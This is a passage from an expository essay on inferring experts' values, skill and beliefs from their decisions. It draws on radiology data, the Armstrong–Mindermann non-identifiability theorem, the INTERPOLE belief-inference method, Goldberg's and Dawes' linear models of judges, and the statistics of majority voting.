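To see how much skill and values each matter, Chan and colleagues simulated radiologists who all had average skill but kept their own values. The variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39 percent and the variation in miss rates by 78 percent. When they gave everyone the same values and left skill unchanged, the variation in diagnosis rates fell by 29 percent and the variation in miss rates hardly changed. Values therefore affected how often radiologists made a diagnosis, but skill accounted for almost all of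 the explained variation in misses.

### Why a less skilled radiologist diagnoses more

Consider two radiologists with the same values, both with c = 0.13. One has a skill of 0.76 and the other 0.93. They follow the same rule, which is to diagnose any patient whose probability of pneumonia is at least 13 percent. With the estimated cutoff of v₀ = 1.635, which means that 5.1 percent of patients have pneumonia, the model gives these results:

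| Per 1,000 patients | Skill 0.76 | Skill 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with pneumonia | 118 | 95 |
| Correct diagnoses | 36 | 46 |
| False alarms | 82 | 49 |
| Missed cases | 15 | 5 |

The less skilled radiologist diagnoses more patients because she is unsure about more of them. Her colleague can tell that many of these patients have only a 3 percent chance of being ill, and sends them home. The less skilled radiologist can't distinguish them from patients who are ill, so she puts them all at 15 or 20 percent. Since she considers a miss much worse than a false alarm, she is right to diagnose them, given what she can see.

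This only holds above a certain level of skill. A radiologist who learned nothing from X-rays would put every patient at 5.1 percent, below the 13 percent threshold, and diagnose nobody. With these values, more skill leads to more diagnoses up to a correlation of about 0.72 and to fewer after that. Most of the radiologists in the study were above this point.

Both radiologists consider a miss 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. An observer who saw only their diagnosis rates, and assumed that both had average skill, would wrongly attribute the difference in those rates to their values. He would conclude that the less skilled radiologist considers a miss 7.6 times as bad as a false alarm and her colleague 5.2 times. This false difference is about as large as the real one between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

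A program that imitates an expert can go wrong in a similar way. If it cloned the less skilled radiologist perfectly, it would diagnose 118 patients in 1,000 and miss 15 cases, as she does. Suppose engineers improve its reading of X-rays until its skill is 0.93, but keep the diagnosis rate at 118 because they think it reflects her priorities. The program would then diagnose patients whose probability of having the disease was as low as 7.4 percent, as if a miss were 12.5 times as bad as a false alarm. She diagnosed so many patients because her information was poor, so her rate makes no sense for the improved program.

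The same reasoning applies to rules imposed on people. In the simulations, requiring all radiologists to use the same threshold left patients slightly worse off, because less skilled radiologists missed more cases. Having two radiologists read each X-ray and combine what they saw closed 35 percent of the gap between current results and perfect diagnosis. That figure is an upper bound, since it assumes the two radiologists' errors are unrelated.

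*Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* has a small example of the same pattern in another field. Six examiners classified ultrasound findings in the parotid, a salivary gland. The researchers estimated how well each examiner distinguished malignant from benign cases, and separately how readily they called a case malignant. The two examiners who were worst at telling the cases apart also called them malignant most readily. With six people this could easily be coincidence, but we would also expect it if all six wanted to avoid missing a cancer.

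### Any behavior fits any goal

The radiology study separates values from skill using a model of how radiologists choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the two can't be separated without such a model, no matter how many decisions are observed.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner includes her skill, biases, habits and anything else that affects how she acts on what she wants. Her policy is p(R). They assume that the observer already knows what this policy would have her do in every situation, so watching her further would teach him nothing. He has to infer p and R from the policy.

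By the theorem, for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. To prove this, we can choose a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So the doctor's decisions are compatible with wanting to save patients, wanting to harm them, or wanting something unrelated to them.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three especially simple explanations that fit any behavior at all, which they call degenerate. They also show how to turn any sensible explanation into its opposite. Let −p be the planner that does with a reward function what p would have done with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), and the two minus signs cancel. For the emergency doctor, the possible explanations include these:

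| What she wants | How she chooses | What a machine serving her goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Few mistakes, with misses nine times as bad (the sensible explanation) | Well, with some errors | Avoid her errors |
| Nothing, since every action scores zero | By a fixed list of responses | Anything |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Copy her, errors included |
| To avoid exactly what she does | By always taking the worst option | Anything she would not do |
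| Many mistakes, especially misses (the sensible explanation reversed) | By serving the opposite of her goal, with the same errors | Cause as many misses as it can |

All five predict the same decisions in every situation, so someone who wants to predict or copy the doctor doesn't need to choose between them. The choice matters only if a machine is supposed to pursue her goals, but then it matters a great deal. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, there is a reward function consistent with the doctor's behavior under which the machine loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose under any reward function.

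Several reward functions can fit the decisions of an expert who always acts optimally, but an observer can in principle resolve most of this ambiguity by watching her in many different environments. This does not work when the observer must also infer how rational she is, because each explanation in the table fits her decisions in every environment.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't choose among these explanations by preferring the simplest one that fits, even though four of them sound absurd. That preference is the usual way around similar theorems, which show that learning in general is impossible without assumptions.

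They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the shortest program for the doctor's policy is 1,000 lines long. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function produces the policy, and the code to do that takes only a few more lines. So no explanation can be much shorter than 1,000 lines, or it would provide a shorter program for the policy. But the degenerate explanations are barely longer than the policy. The one in which she wants to do exactly what she does consists of the 1,000 lines plus perhaps ten more, which give a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy produces and 0 to everything else, and pick the action with the highest reward.

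The sensible explanation must also specify which of her decisions were errors and how large those errors were, and the policy doesn't contain this information. In one experiment, people offered more or less money for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. A sensible explanation of their behavior would have to specify how far the digits distorted each offer and why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. When psychologists studied a puzzle about choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

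Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate explanations are close to the shortest possible in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer, and support this with examples like those above. Complexity depends on the language, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

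However, the conclusion doesn't depend much on the conjecture. If the doctor were so regular that a single threshold described all her decisions, the sensible explanation might be about as short as the policy, but it would only tie with the degenerate explanations. The reverse of the sensible explanation is also never more than two minus signs longer, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether she wants to save her patients or kill them.

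If we ask the doctor what she wants, her answer is also behavior, and we have to interpret it like the rest of her behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open that we can know what other people want. We constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and we often agree, so we must share some assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these "normative assumptions". A machine has to be given them because it cannot find them in the behavior.

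### When the observer assumes the wrong kind of error

Observers usually assume the noisily rational choice rule, under which a person chooses better options more often than worse ones. This excludes the absurd explanations but allows only for random errors. People also make systematic errors, and an observer who relies on the rule can then infer the wrong values.

Suppose a doctor has c = 0.1, so she considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. Eighty of her patients have a probability of 0.40. Forty of them have a warning sign on the electrocardiogram that she knows well, and she treats them all. The other 40 have one that she always mistakes for a harmless variation, and she sends them all home. An observer who knows the probabilities but not her blind spot sees her treat half of these patients. Under the noisily rational rule, a doctor treats half of the patients whose probability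 equals her threshold, so he concludes that c = 0.4 and that she considers a miss only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

Real experts seem to have blind spots of this kind. *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* reports that radiologists' perceptual errors were more consistent within each person than between people. The researchers could test only a limited number of radiologists, but they analyzed each one separately and conclude that these individual differences can be larger than what radiologists have in common. An observer who treats such errors as random noise models the expert incorrectly, and a correction that works for one radiologist may not work for another.

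If the noisily rational rule used a lower β for decisions likely to be unreliable, the doctor's 40 mistaken decisions would count for less. The rule would still misrepresent them, because even at β = 0 it predicts that she treats half of those patients, and she treats none.

Another approach is to include specific biases in the model. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with biases such as looking only a short way ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards. This works if the observer has thought of the right bias. A more flexible method starts with a noisily rational planner and lets the program adjust it to fit the behavior of someone who errs systematically. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such attempt promising. It still depends on people being close enough to noisily rational for that planner to be a good starting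 point.

A wrong assumption can be worse than none, because an observer who has fitted the wrong model to thousands of decisions will be confident in it, while one who admits that he doesn't know the doctor's values may be cautious. For this reason, Armstrong and Mindermann think it is desirable in some settings to assume as little as possible.

### What the radiology study assumes

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about behavior alone. Chan and colleagues also know what happened to many of the patients, and they add several assumptions about how radiologists work:

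| What the study uses | Data or assumption |
|---|---|
| Who read each X-ray, whether the patient got a diagnosis, and whether a later visit recorded pneumonia | Data |
| Radiologists at the same place and time get similar patients | Assumption, checked against 77 characteristics |
| A missed pneumonia leads to a recorded diagnosis within ten days | Assumption, partly checked on patients who mostly used veterans' hospitals |
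| Every radiologist would rather be right than wrong | Assumption |
| Signals follow a normal distribution, and one number describes skill | Assumption |
| Each radiologist knows her own skill and picks the best threshold for her values | Assumption |

The theorem still holds when the outcomes are known. Imagine a radiologist who wanted patients to go home with pneumonia, but always did the opposite of what would achieve this. She would make the same diagnoses as a well-meaning colleague of equal skill, and the same patients would come back ill. From the outcomes we can learn how often her diagnoses match the patients' conditions, but not whether she wanted them to match. Chan and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that a correct decision is always worth more to a radiologist than a wrong one. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though hardly anyone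 would object to it.

The last two assumptions in the table are more open to doubt, but the finding that radiologists differ in skill doesn't depend on them. It follows from the diagnosis and miss rates, as long as patients are comparable and each radiologist diagnoses the patients who look most ill to her. Estimating each radiologist's skill also requires normally distributed signals. The claim that radiologists consider a miss 6.71 times as bad as a false positive requires every assumption in the table, so it is the least secure of the three.

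Without assuming that radiologists know their own skill, Chan and colleagues can still recover a radiologist's true skill and her threshold from the data. They can't separate her values from her belief about her skill, because the threshold depends on both and many combinations of the two produce the same threshold. When the researchers assumed that all radiologists had the average values, differences in self-assessment could explain almost all the differences in thresholds. Under that assumption, skilled radiologists judged themselves fairly accurately, while less skilled ones tended to overrate themselves. For a minority of radiologists, no belief about skill could explain the threshold.

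Suppose a radiologist has a skill of 0.76 but uses the threshold that suits someone with a skill of 0.93 and average values. If she knows her own skill, she must consider a miss only 5.1 times as bad as a false alarm. If she believes her skill is 0.93, she considers a miss 6.7 times as bad and is overconfident. A machine built to serve her values would diagnose patients whose probability of disease is at least 16 percent in the first case and 13 percent in the second. Her past decisions are consistent with both explanations, but showing her how many cases she had missed might help distinguish them. She would have reason to start diagnosing more patients if she had been overconfident, but not if she already knew her own skill.

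## Can the expert's changing beliefs be reconstructed from a series of decisions?

Many experts decide in stages. A doctor orders a blood test, looks at the result, and then orders a scan or sends the patient home. The record holds several decisions about one patient, whereas the radiologists' records held only one per patient. The doctor's belief changes between these decisions, and an observer who knows which results she saw might be able to reconstruct those changes.

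### How beliefs change as evidence arrives

The usual model for such decisions is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has a hidden state (the patient is ill or healthy), a set of actions, a set of results that each action can produce, the probabilities that connect these, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The expert never sees the state, so she chooses actions based on her belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state.

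*DECIDE-Lab* (2026), a framework for choosing laboratory tests, includes an example from an emergency department. A patient has a 0.25 probability of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the doctor should treat if the probability is above 0.50. She can first order a rapid test, which is positive in 85 percent of patients with sepsis and 30 percent of those without it. A negative result would lower the probability to 0.07, and a positive one would raise it to 0.49, just below the treatment threshold. After a positive result, a second, more specific test is worth ordering because it would raise the probability to 0.88 or lower it to 0.21.

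The formula for updating a belief is

b_{t+1}(s′) = (1/Z) · O(z_t | a_t, s′) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a_t) · b_t(s).

Here b_t(s) is her belief at step t that the state is s, T is the probability that the patient moves from state s to state s′ after action a_t, and O is the probability of the result z_t if the state is now s′. Dividing by Z makes the new beliefs add up to 1. She works out how the patient's condition may have changed since the last step, then shifts her belief toward the conditions that make the new result likely.

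Often a test gives information about the state without changing it, and *Case-Guided Sequential Assay Planning in Drug Discovery* (2026) points out that the belief update then reduces to multiplication. With two states, the odds of illness after a result are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the result is among ill patients than among healthy ones. For the rapid sepsis test, the ratio is 0.85/0.30 = 2.83, which raises the odds from 0.33 to 0.94 and the probability from 0.25 to 0.49.

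The order of the tests changes the beliefs along the way but not the final belief. *Reframing diagnostic reasoning* (2026) works through three examinations for a shoulder injury that together raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.63. The probability reaches 0.51 after one examination if the most informative one comes first, but is 0.42 after two if it comes last. A doctor who acts at 0.50 would therefore act after the first examination in one sequence and after the third in the other.

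### One scan, two explanations

Suppose a doctor believes that a patient has a 0.20 probability of some disease, so the odds are 0.25. A test comes back positive and she orders a scan. Two explanations fit her decision. She may take the result as tripling the odds, which raises the probability to 0.43, and order scans above 0.40. Or she may take it as doubling the odds, which raises the probability to 0.33, and order scans above 0.30.

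The observer can't settle this by assuming that she reads the test correctly. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which 76 percent of participants, including some medical professionals, failed to calculate the probability of disease after a positive test. More patients with one positive result won't settle it either, because the two explanations then agree almost perfectly, whatever the patient's starting probability. They come apart for patients with no positive results or with two:

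| Positive results so far | If she triples the odds and scans above 0.40, she scans patients who started above | If she doubles the odds and scans above 0.30, she scans patients who started above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| One | 0.182 | 0.176 |
| Two | 0.069 | 0.097 |

An observer could therefore tell the two doctors apart using an untested patient who starts at 0.35, since only the doctor with the lower boundary would scan him. A patient who starts at 0.08 and has two positive results would also distinguish them. The doctor who triples the odds reaches 0.44 and orders the scan, while the one who doubles them reaches 0.26 and doesn't. In both cases the observer has to know where the doctor's belief started.

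### How INTERPOLE works

Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining by Imitating*, propose INTERPOLE, a method that jointly estimates how the expert reads the evidence and where her decision boundaries lie. The analyst supplies the recorded actions and results, and a list of the conditions the expert is considering, such as "healthy" and "ill".

The first part of the model is her understanding of the disease, which consists of her starting belief and the probabilities T and O in the update formula. These numbers represent what she believes, which can differ from how the disease and the tests really behave.

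The second part turns beliefs into actions. Each action a has a point μ_a in the space of possible beliefs, and the probability that she takes it is

π(a | b) = exp(−η‖b − μ_a‖²) / Σ_a′ exp(−η‖b − μ_a′‖²).

The expert is most likely to take the action whose point is closest to her current belief, so the boundary between two actions lies halfway between their points. If "scan" is at 0.60 and "no scan" is at 0.20, the boundary is at 0.40. The number η determines how abruptly her behavior changes there. The formula looks like the noisily rational choice rule, but it uses distance where that rule uses value, so the analyst doesn't have to assume that her boundaries serve any goal well.

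To fit the model, the program starts with a guess for all of these numbers and uses it to calculate how probable each possible course of the illness is for each patient. It then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the recorded results and decisions, taken together, more probable, and repeats the process until it finds no further improvement. The analyst can also give the program a prior, which makes some values more plausible than others from the start.

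The test results move the estimates toward the tests' actual accuracy, and the decisions move them toward beliefs that would explain what the expert did. If the program instead learned the tests' accuracy from the results alone and fitted the boundaries afterwards, it would assume that she interprets every test correctly.

Hüyük and colleagues considered inferring a reward function instead of boundaries. They show that making each adjustment would then be at least as hard as solving a POMDP, which is impractical here. With boundaries, the program can calculate each adjustment directly.

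### Simulated doctors

In the first simulation, half of the patients are ill, and the test is wrong 40 percent of the time for ill and healthy patients alike. The doctor keeps testing until she is ready to declare the patient ill or healthy. INTERPOLE and four other methods predicted when she would stop about equally well, but INTERPOLE's error in reconstructing her beliefs was about one fortieth of the next best method's.

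In the second simulation, the doctor believes that the test misses 20 percent of ill patients, but it misses 40 percent. She therefore cuts the odds of illness to a third of their previous value (0.2/0.6) after each negative result, and after two she is 90 percent sure that the patient is healthy. She should be only 69 percent sure, because each negative result should cut the odds only to two thirds (0.4/0.6).

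INTERPOLE and a rival method that first learned the test's real accuracy both found that the expert tends to declare patients healthy after two negative results. INTERPOLE correctly inferred that she does this once she is about 90 percent sure they are healthy, but the rival put her threshold at about 70 percent. Someone who relied on the rival would urge her to be more careful, when she actually needs to know the test's real error rate.

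These simulations are favorable to INTERPOLE because the simulated doctor forms beliefs and chooses actions exactly as the method assumes. In the second simulation, the researchers also had to give the program her starting belief, because it had trouble separating that belief from her reading of the test. For example, a doctor who starts out thinking that 20 percent of patients are ill, and who reads the test correctly, is also 90 percent sure after two negatives.

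### Real Alzheimer's patients

Hüyük and colleagues then applied INTERPOLE to 1,626 patients from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, most of whom had about three visits, six months apart. The possible states were normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. At each visit the clinician had a cognitive rating and decided whether to order a brain MRI.

Each patient's estimated beliefs form a path through a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each of the three states. One patient had no MRI at the first two visits, although the fitted model strongly favored one. An MRI at the third visit moved the estimated belief to near certainty of impairment, which the clinician could apparently have reached 12 months earlier. The researchers found this pattern in 6.5 percent of patients and in 9.3 percent of those over 75. They also calculated how other scan results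 would have changed the belief, and concluded that 19 percent of scans may have been unnecessary because no result would have changed it much.

All of these figures depend on inferred beliefs. The researchers had no record of what clinicians actually believed about the real patients, so they could measure only how well the model predicted decisions. Given one visit with an MRI and one without, INTERPOLE assigns the higher probability of a scan to the visit with the MRI about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A behavior clone with no explicit beliefs does so 61 percent of the time. Explicit beliefs therefore reduce accuracy very little, but neither model accounts for much of what led clinicians to order scans. INTERPOLE also fitted one set of beliefs and boundaries to all the patients, as if a single clinician had made every decision, although the radiology study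 suggests that doctors can differ a good deal in both.

Hüyük and colleagues surveyed nine clinicians from four countries to find out whether the output made sense to doctors, without telling them which method was the researchers' own. The clinicians saw a patient's history as the latest visit only, as a full list of actions and results, and as a path of beliefs. All nine said the path of beliefs expressed a given hypothesis most readily. Seven preferred to see the fitted policy as decision boundaries rather than as a reward function.

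The survey shows that these clinicians liked the format. It can't show that the beliefs were right, because it had no question about whether the treating clinicians had held them. One respondent said the triangle was the clearest picture but conveyed the least data.

Another clinician, who also liked the triangle, disputed the slide's explanation that the MRI had made the patient's impairment apparent. The clinician called this false because the cognitive rating had already shown the decline, and guidelines recommend MRI mainly to exclude other causes, such as those that need surgery. If the doctor ordered the scan for that reason, INTERPOLE could not have recovered it, because "some other cause" was not among the three states the model was given.

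### Assuming the reward, or assuming rationality

Inverse decision modeling, a framework from Jarrett and colleagues, includes INTERPOLE as one case and lets the analyst choose what to assume and what to infer. In their main example, they assume a reward function that represents what the doctor ought to pursue, and infer how she falls short of it.

In one simulation, a test is right 70 percent of the time, and two doctors both tend to diagnose the disease after two positive results, when an ideal doctor would wait for three. Starting from even odds, a doctor who reads the test correctly would put the probability of disease at 0.84 after two positives and 0.93 after three. One doctor reads the test correctly but is willing to diagnose at the lower probability. The other overreacts to the evidence. If she believed the test was 80 percent accurate, for example, she would put the probability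 at 0.94 after two positives.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning attributed both doctors' decisions to their values. It estimated that the first doctor weighted a wrong diagnosis 2.60 times as heavily as a right one, and the second 2.70 times, but the true figure for both was 3.60. Given the true rewards, Jarrett and colleagues' method could distinguish the two doctors.

With real doctors, the analyst has to choose the rewards. Jarrett and colleagues also studied the Alzheimer's data, assuming a penalty of 1 for each MRI and a reward of 2.5 for reaching 90 percent certainty. They concluded that clinicians were less optimistic about women, patients over 75 and carriers of a risk gene. Different assumed rewards could have changed that conclusion. They describe their results as an "as-if" interpretation of behavior rather than a claim about what clinicians actually think, and leave open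 when the inferred quantities are identifiable.

Neuroscientists who study animals developed a third approach, inverse rational control. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, assume that an animal has its own, possibly wrong, model of the world and does the best it can according to that model. They call this "rational but not optimal". Xaq Pitkow, one of the researchers, explained the method to Cashin-Garbutt (2021) in *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*. The researchers give the animal's task to a family of artificial agents, each of which behaves optimally for a different world, and look for the agent that behaves most like the animal. They use that agent's model, rewards and beliefs as estimates of the animal's own.

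The method recovered the right answers for simulated agents that were rational in this sense. But because it infers rewards as well as beliefs, it has to assume that the expert is rational, an assumption INTERPOLE avoids. If a doctor's decision boundary is just a bad habit, inverse rational control will search for rewards that make the habit rational.

Neuroscientists have an advantage because they can look for the inferred beliefs in brain activity. Pitkow said in Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts* that if the beliefs and the activity change in parallel, "then we have confidence" that the model captures the relevant computations. His group tried this on an artificial neural network that had learned a foraging task, and found activity in the network that corresponded to the beliefs inferred from its behavior.

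### Comparing recovered beliefs with stated ones

Researchers could check the recovered beliefs against probabilities that doctors report as they work, but nobody seems to have published such a test with experts in 2025 or 2026. Some recent work makes the comparison harder. *OICycle* (Fartiyal, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, trained on 72,075 hospital admissions, that summarizes each patient's history in a "belief" to help predict what clinicians will do next. The model recovered 35 percent of their next interventions, against 25 percent for a version without the history. But the belief is a probability distribution over lists of 512 numbers with no set meaning, so a doctor could not say whether she had held it.

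*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) provides the closest recent test, using language models. It examines whether the probabilities a model states could be the ones it acts on. If they are, someone who already knows the stated probability should learn nothing more about the true state from the model's action. The same test would work for a doctor who gives many patients a 0.30 probability of being ill. If the ones she scans turn out to be ill more often than the ones she doesn't, she must be acting on something other than that number, perhaps something that was never recorded.

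Stated beliefs are also imperfect measurements. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyzed experiments on ordinary participants and found that some reported probabilities consistently too close to one half. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), on people working with AI systems, found that many reports barely changed when new information arrived. Each person gave ten reports per task, which can be too few to tell different models of updating apart. The Alzheimer's patients typically had three visits each, so a clinician would have to state her beliefs about many patients before an observer could tell how she updates her beliefs.

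## Does a copy inherit the expert's inconsistency?

The emergency doctor sometimes treats one patient and sends home another with the same evidence, perhaps because she is tired or the waiting room is full. Her decisions, including these slips, are what a program learns from, but it doesn't have to repeat the slips. In 1970, a psychologist showed that a simple model of an expert can be more accurate than the expert.

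### Clinicians against models of themselves

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using 11 personality test scores per patient. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed each patient as either psychotic or neurotic, so Goldberg could compare the ratings with the diagnoses.

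For each clinician, he fitted a linear model, choosing the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that clinician's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to fit the models. He then measured how strongly the ratings and the models' predictions correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation averaged 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for the models. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the clinician they imitated.

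A model can look better than it is when tested on the cases used to fit it, so Goldberg also fitted models to a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest. The models still outperformed their clinicians in 79 percent of comparisons, but the advantage varied between hospitals. In one sample of 200 patients, every model outperformed its clinician, while in another of 181, the average clinician scored 0.20 and the average model 0.13.

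The models have an advantage over the clinician because they always give the same answer to the same scores. A clinician's judgment varies with boredom, tiredness and illness, and the fitted weights leave out this variation because it can't be predicted from the 11 scores. But a weighted sum also leaves out any sound judgment it can't express, such as knowing that a high score on one scale matters only if another score is low. The copy is more accurate than the clinician if removing the variation improves accuracy more than losing that judgment reduces it.

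Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, reviewed eleven comparisons between experts' forecasts and forecasts from models of those experts. The models were more accurate in eight, less accurate in one, and tied with the experts in two.

### The lens model equation

Psychologists can calculate how much a copy gains and loses with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. The analyst starts with a set of cues, such as test scores, and fits two weighted sums to them. One predicts the expert's judgments and the other predicts the truth. The expert's accuracy r, the correlation between her judgments and the truth, is then

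r = G · Re · Rs + C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²).

The equation splits the judgments and the truth each into a part the cues predict and a remainder. In a least-squares fit, the remainders are uncorrelated with the cues, so the predicted parts produce the first term and the remainders produce the second.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these quantities for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 individual judgments. The table gives their averages beside those for Goldberg's clinicians:

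| Term | What it measures | Goldberg's clinicians | Average of 259 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | How closely the two models' predictions agree | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Re | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Rs | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the expert's judgments | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| C | How far the two remainders are correlated | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| r | The expert's accuracy | 0.28 | 0.55 |
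| G · Re | The accuracy of the model of the expert | 0.31 | 0.64 |

The model's accuracy is G · Re because the model follows its own weights perfectly, so Rs = 1 and the second term vanishes.

Suppose a doctor has G = 0.9, Re = 0.6 and Rs = 0.7. The copy scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If C = 0, the doctor scores 0.54 × 0.7 = 0.38, and the copy is clearly better. If C = 0.4, the second term adds 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.714 = 0.23, so she scores 0.61 and the copy is worse. The two are equal when C is about 0.28.

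C is close to zero when her departures from the weighted sum are only noise. It is positive when she tends to depart from it in the right direction, either because she combines the cues in a way a weighted sum can't represent or because she knows something that isn't among the cues. Economists who built models of bail judges had to decide which of these explanations applied.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. It was also higher when people had to find the cues themselves (0.13) than when the researchers supplied them (0.03). Models therefore have a smaller advantage over the judges they copy when those judges know more, although the average model still outperformed the judges for every type of task and judge examined. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy on the same cases used to fit the models, and they acknowledge that only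 new cases can provide a real test.

A low Rs doesn't prove that the expert is inconsistent, even though Rs is often called consistency. A doctor who always follows the same complicated rule would also have an Rs below 1. A neural network could learn that rule and keep the knowledge that a weighted sum would lose. Measuring her consistency directly would require showing her the same case twice.

### Why crude weights do nearly as well

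Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, at first thought that a model of an expert works by extracting her sound principles from her erratic behavior. He withdrew this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), writing "I was wrong." He had asked an assistant to build models whose weights were random, except that each cue had to count in the right direction. The 10,000 random models built for each task were, on average, about as accurate as the models of experts.

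Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, lists these average correlations with the truth:

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
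| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights did better than the models of the judges in every task, because changing the weights often has little effect on the result. If two uncorrelated cues X and Y are on the same scale, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though each gives more weight to a different cue.

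The expert remains useful because she knows which cues to look for and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict survival time, but a statistical model based on the features they had recorded did.

The results also depend on how the analyst represents the cues. In one study, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly, and models of the officers classified 72 percent correctly. But when Goldberg rescaled some very unevenly distributed financial ratios and refitted the models, 72 percent of the models beat the officers they were modeled on.

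An accurate copy is therefore weak evidence that the analyst has recovered how the expert weighs the information about a patient, since quite different weights would have predicted about as well. It is even weaker evidence of how she weighs one kind of mistake against another, because these correlations mainly measure how well someone ranks patients, and two doctors who rank patients identically can still have different thresholds for treating them.

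### Random noise and shared bias

Suppose each doctor's estimate of a patient's probability is off by a bias b that all doctors share, plus an independent random error with standard deviation s. The average of n doctors' estimates then has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/n.

If b = 0.05 and s = 0.10, the typical error (the square root of this quantity) is 0.112 for one doctor and 0.054 for the average of 25. Averaging more doctors cannot reduce it below 0.05.

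Fitting a model to a single doctor averages over her cases in a similar way. It removes slips unrelated to the evidence, but keeps any habit that depends on the evidence, including a personal blind spot. Sometimes it would be better to keep the noise. Armstrong says that academic reviewers tend to be biased against surprising findings, so such findings have a better chance of acceptance when reviewers are unreliable.

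Goldberg's data include both kinds of error. The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical clinician or the typical model. Fitting a model to this average lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the noise. The best weighted sum of the same 11 scores, fitted to the actual diagnoses, reached 0.46, so even as a group the clinicians weighted the scores somewhat wrongly.

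Majority voting has the same strength and weakness. Suppose three doctors each judge 70 percent of patients correctly, independently of each other. The chance that all three are right about a patient is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78 percent of the time. With nine such doctors, the majority is right 90 percent of the time.

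Now suppose that a fifth of patients have misleading symptoms, and each doctor is right about only 10 percent of them but 85 percent of the rest. Each doctor is still right 70 percent of the time overall, but voting helps much less:

| Number of doctors | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, some misleading cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
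| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

As more doctors vote, the majority becomes almost certain to be right about the ordinary patients and wrong about the misleading ones. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases that each voter is more likely to get wrong than right.

If ρ is the average correlation between two voters being right, the share of correct votes among n voters varies as much as it would among

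n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. In the example ρ is 0.43, so nine doctors are worth about two independent ones by this measure. At a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

A majority vote can even do worse than its members. Suppose three doctors are each wrong about 30 of 100 patients, and each pair makes the same mistake about 15 patients whom the third doctor gets right. The majority is then wrong about 45 patients. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, shows that a majority's error rate is at most twice the average error rate of its members.

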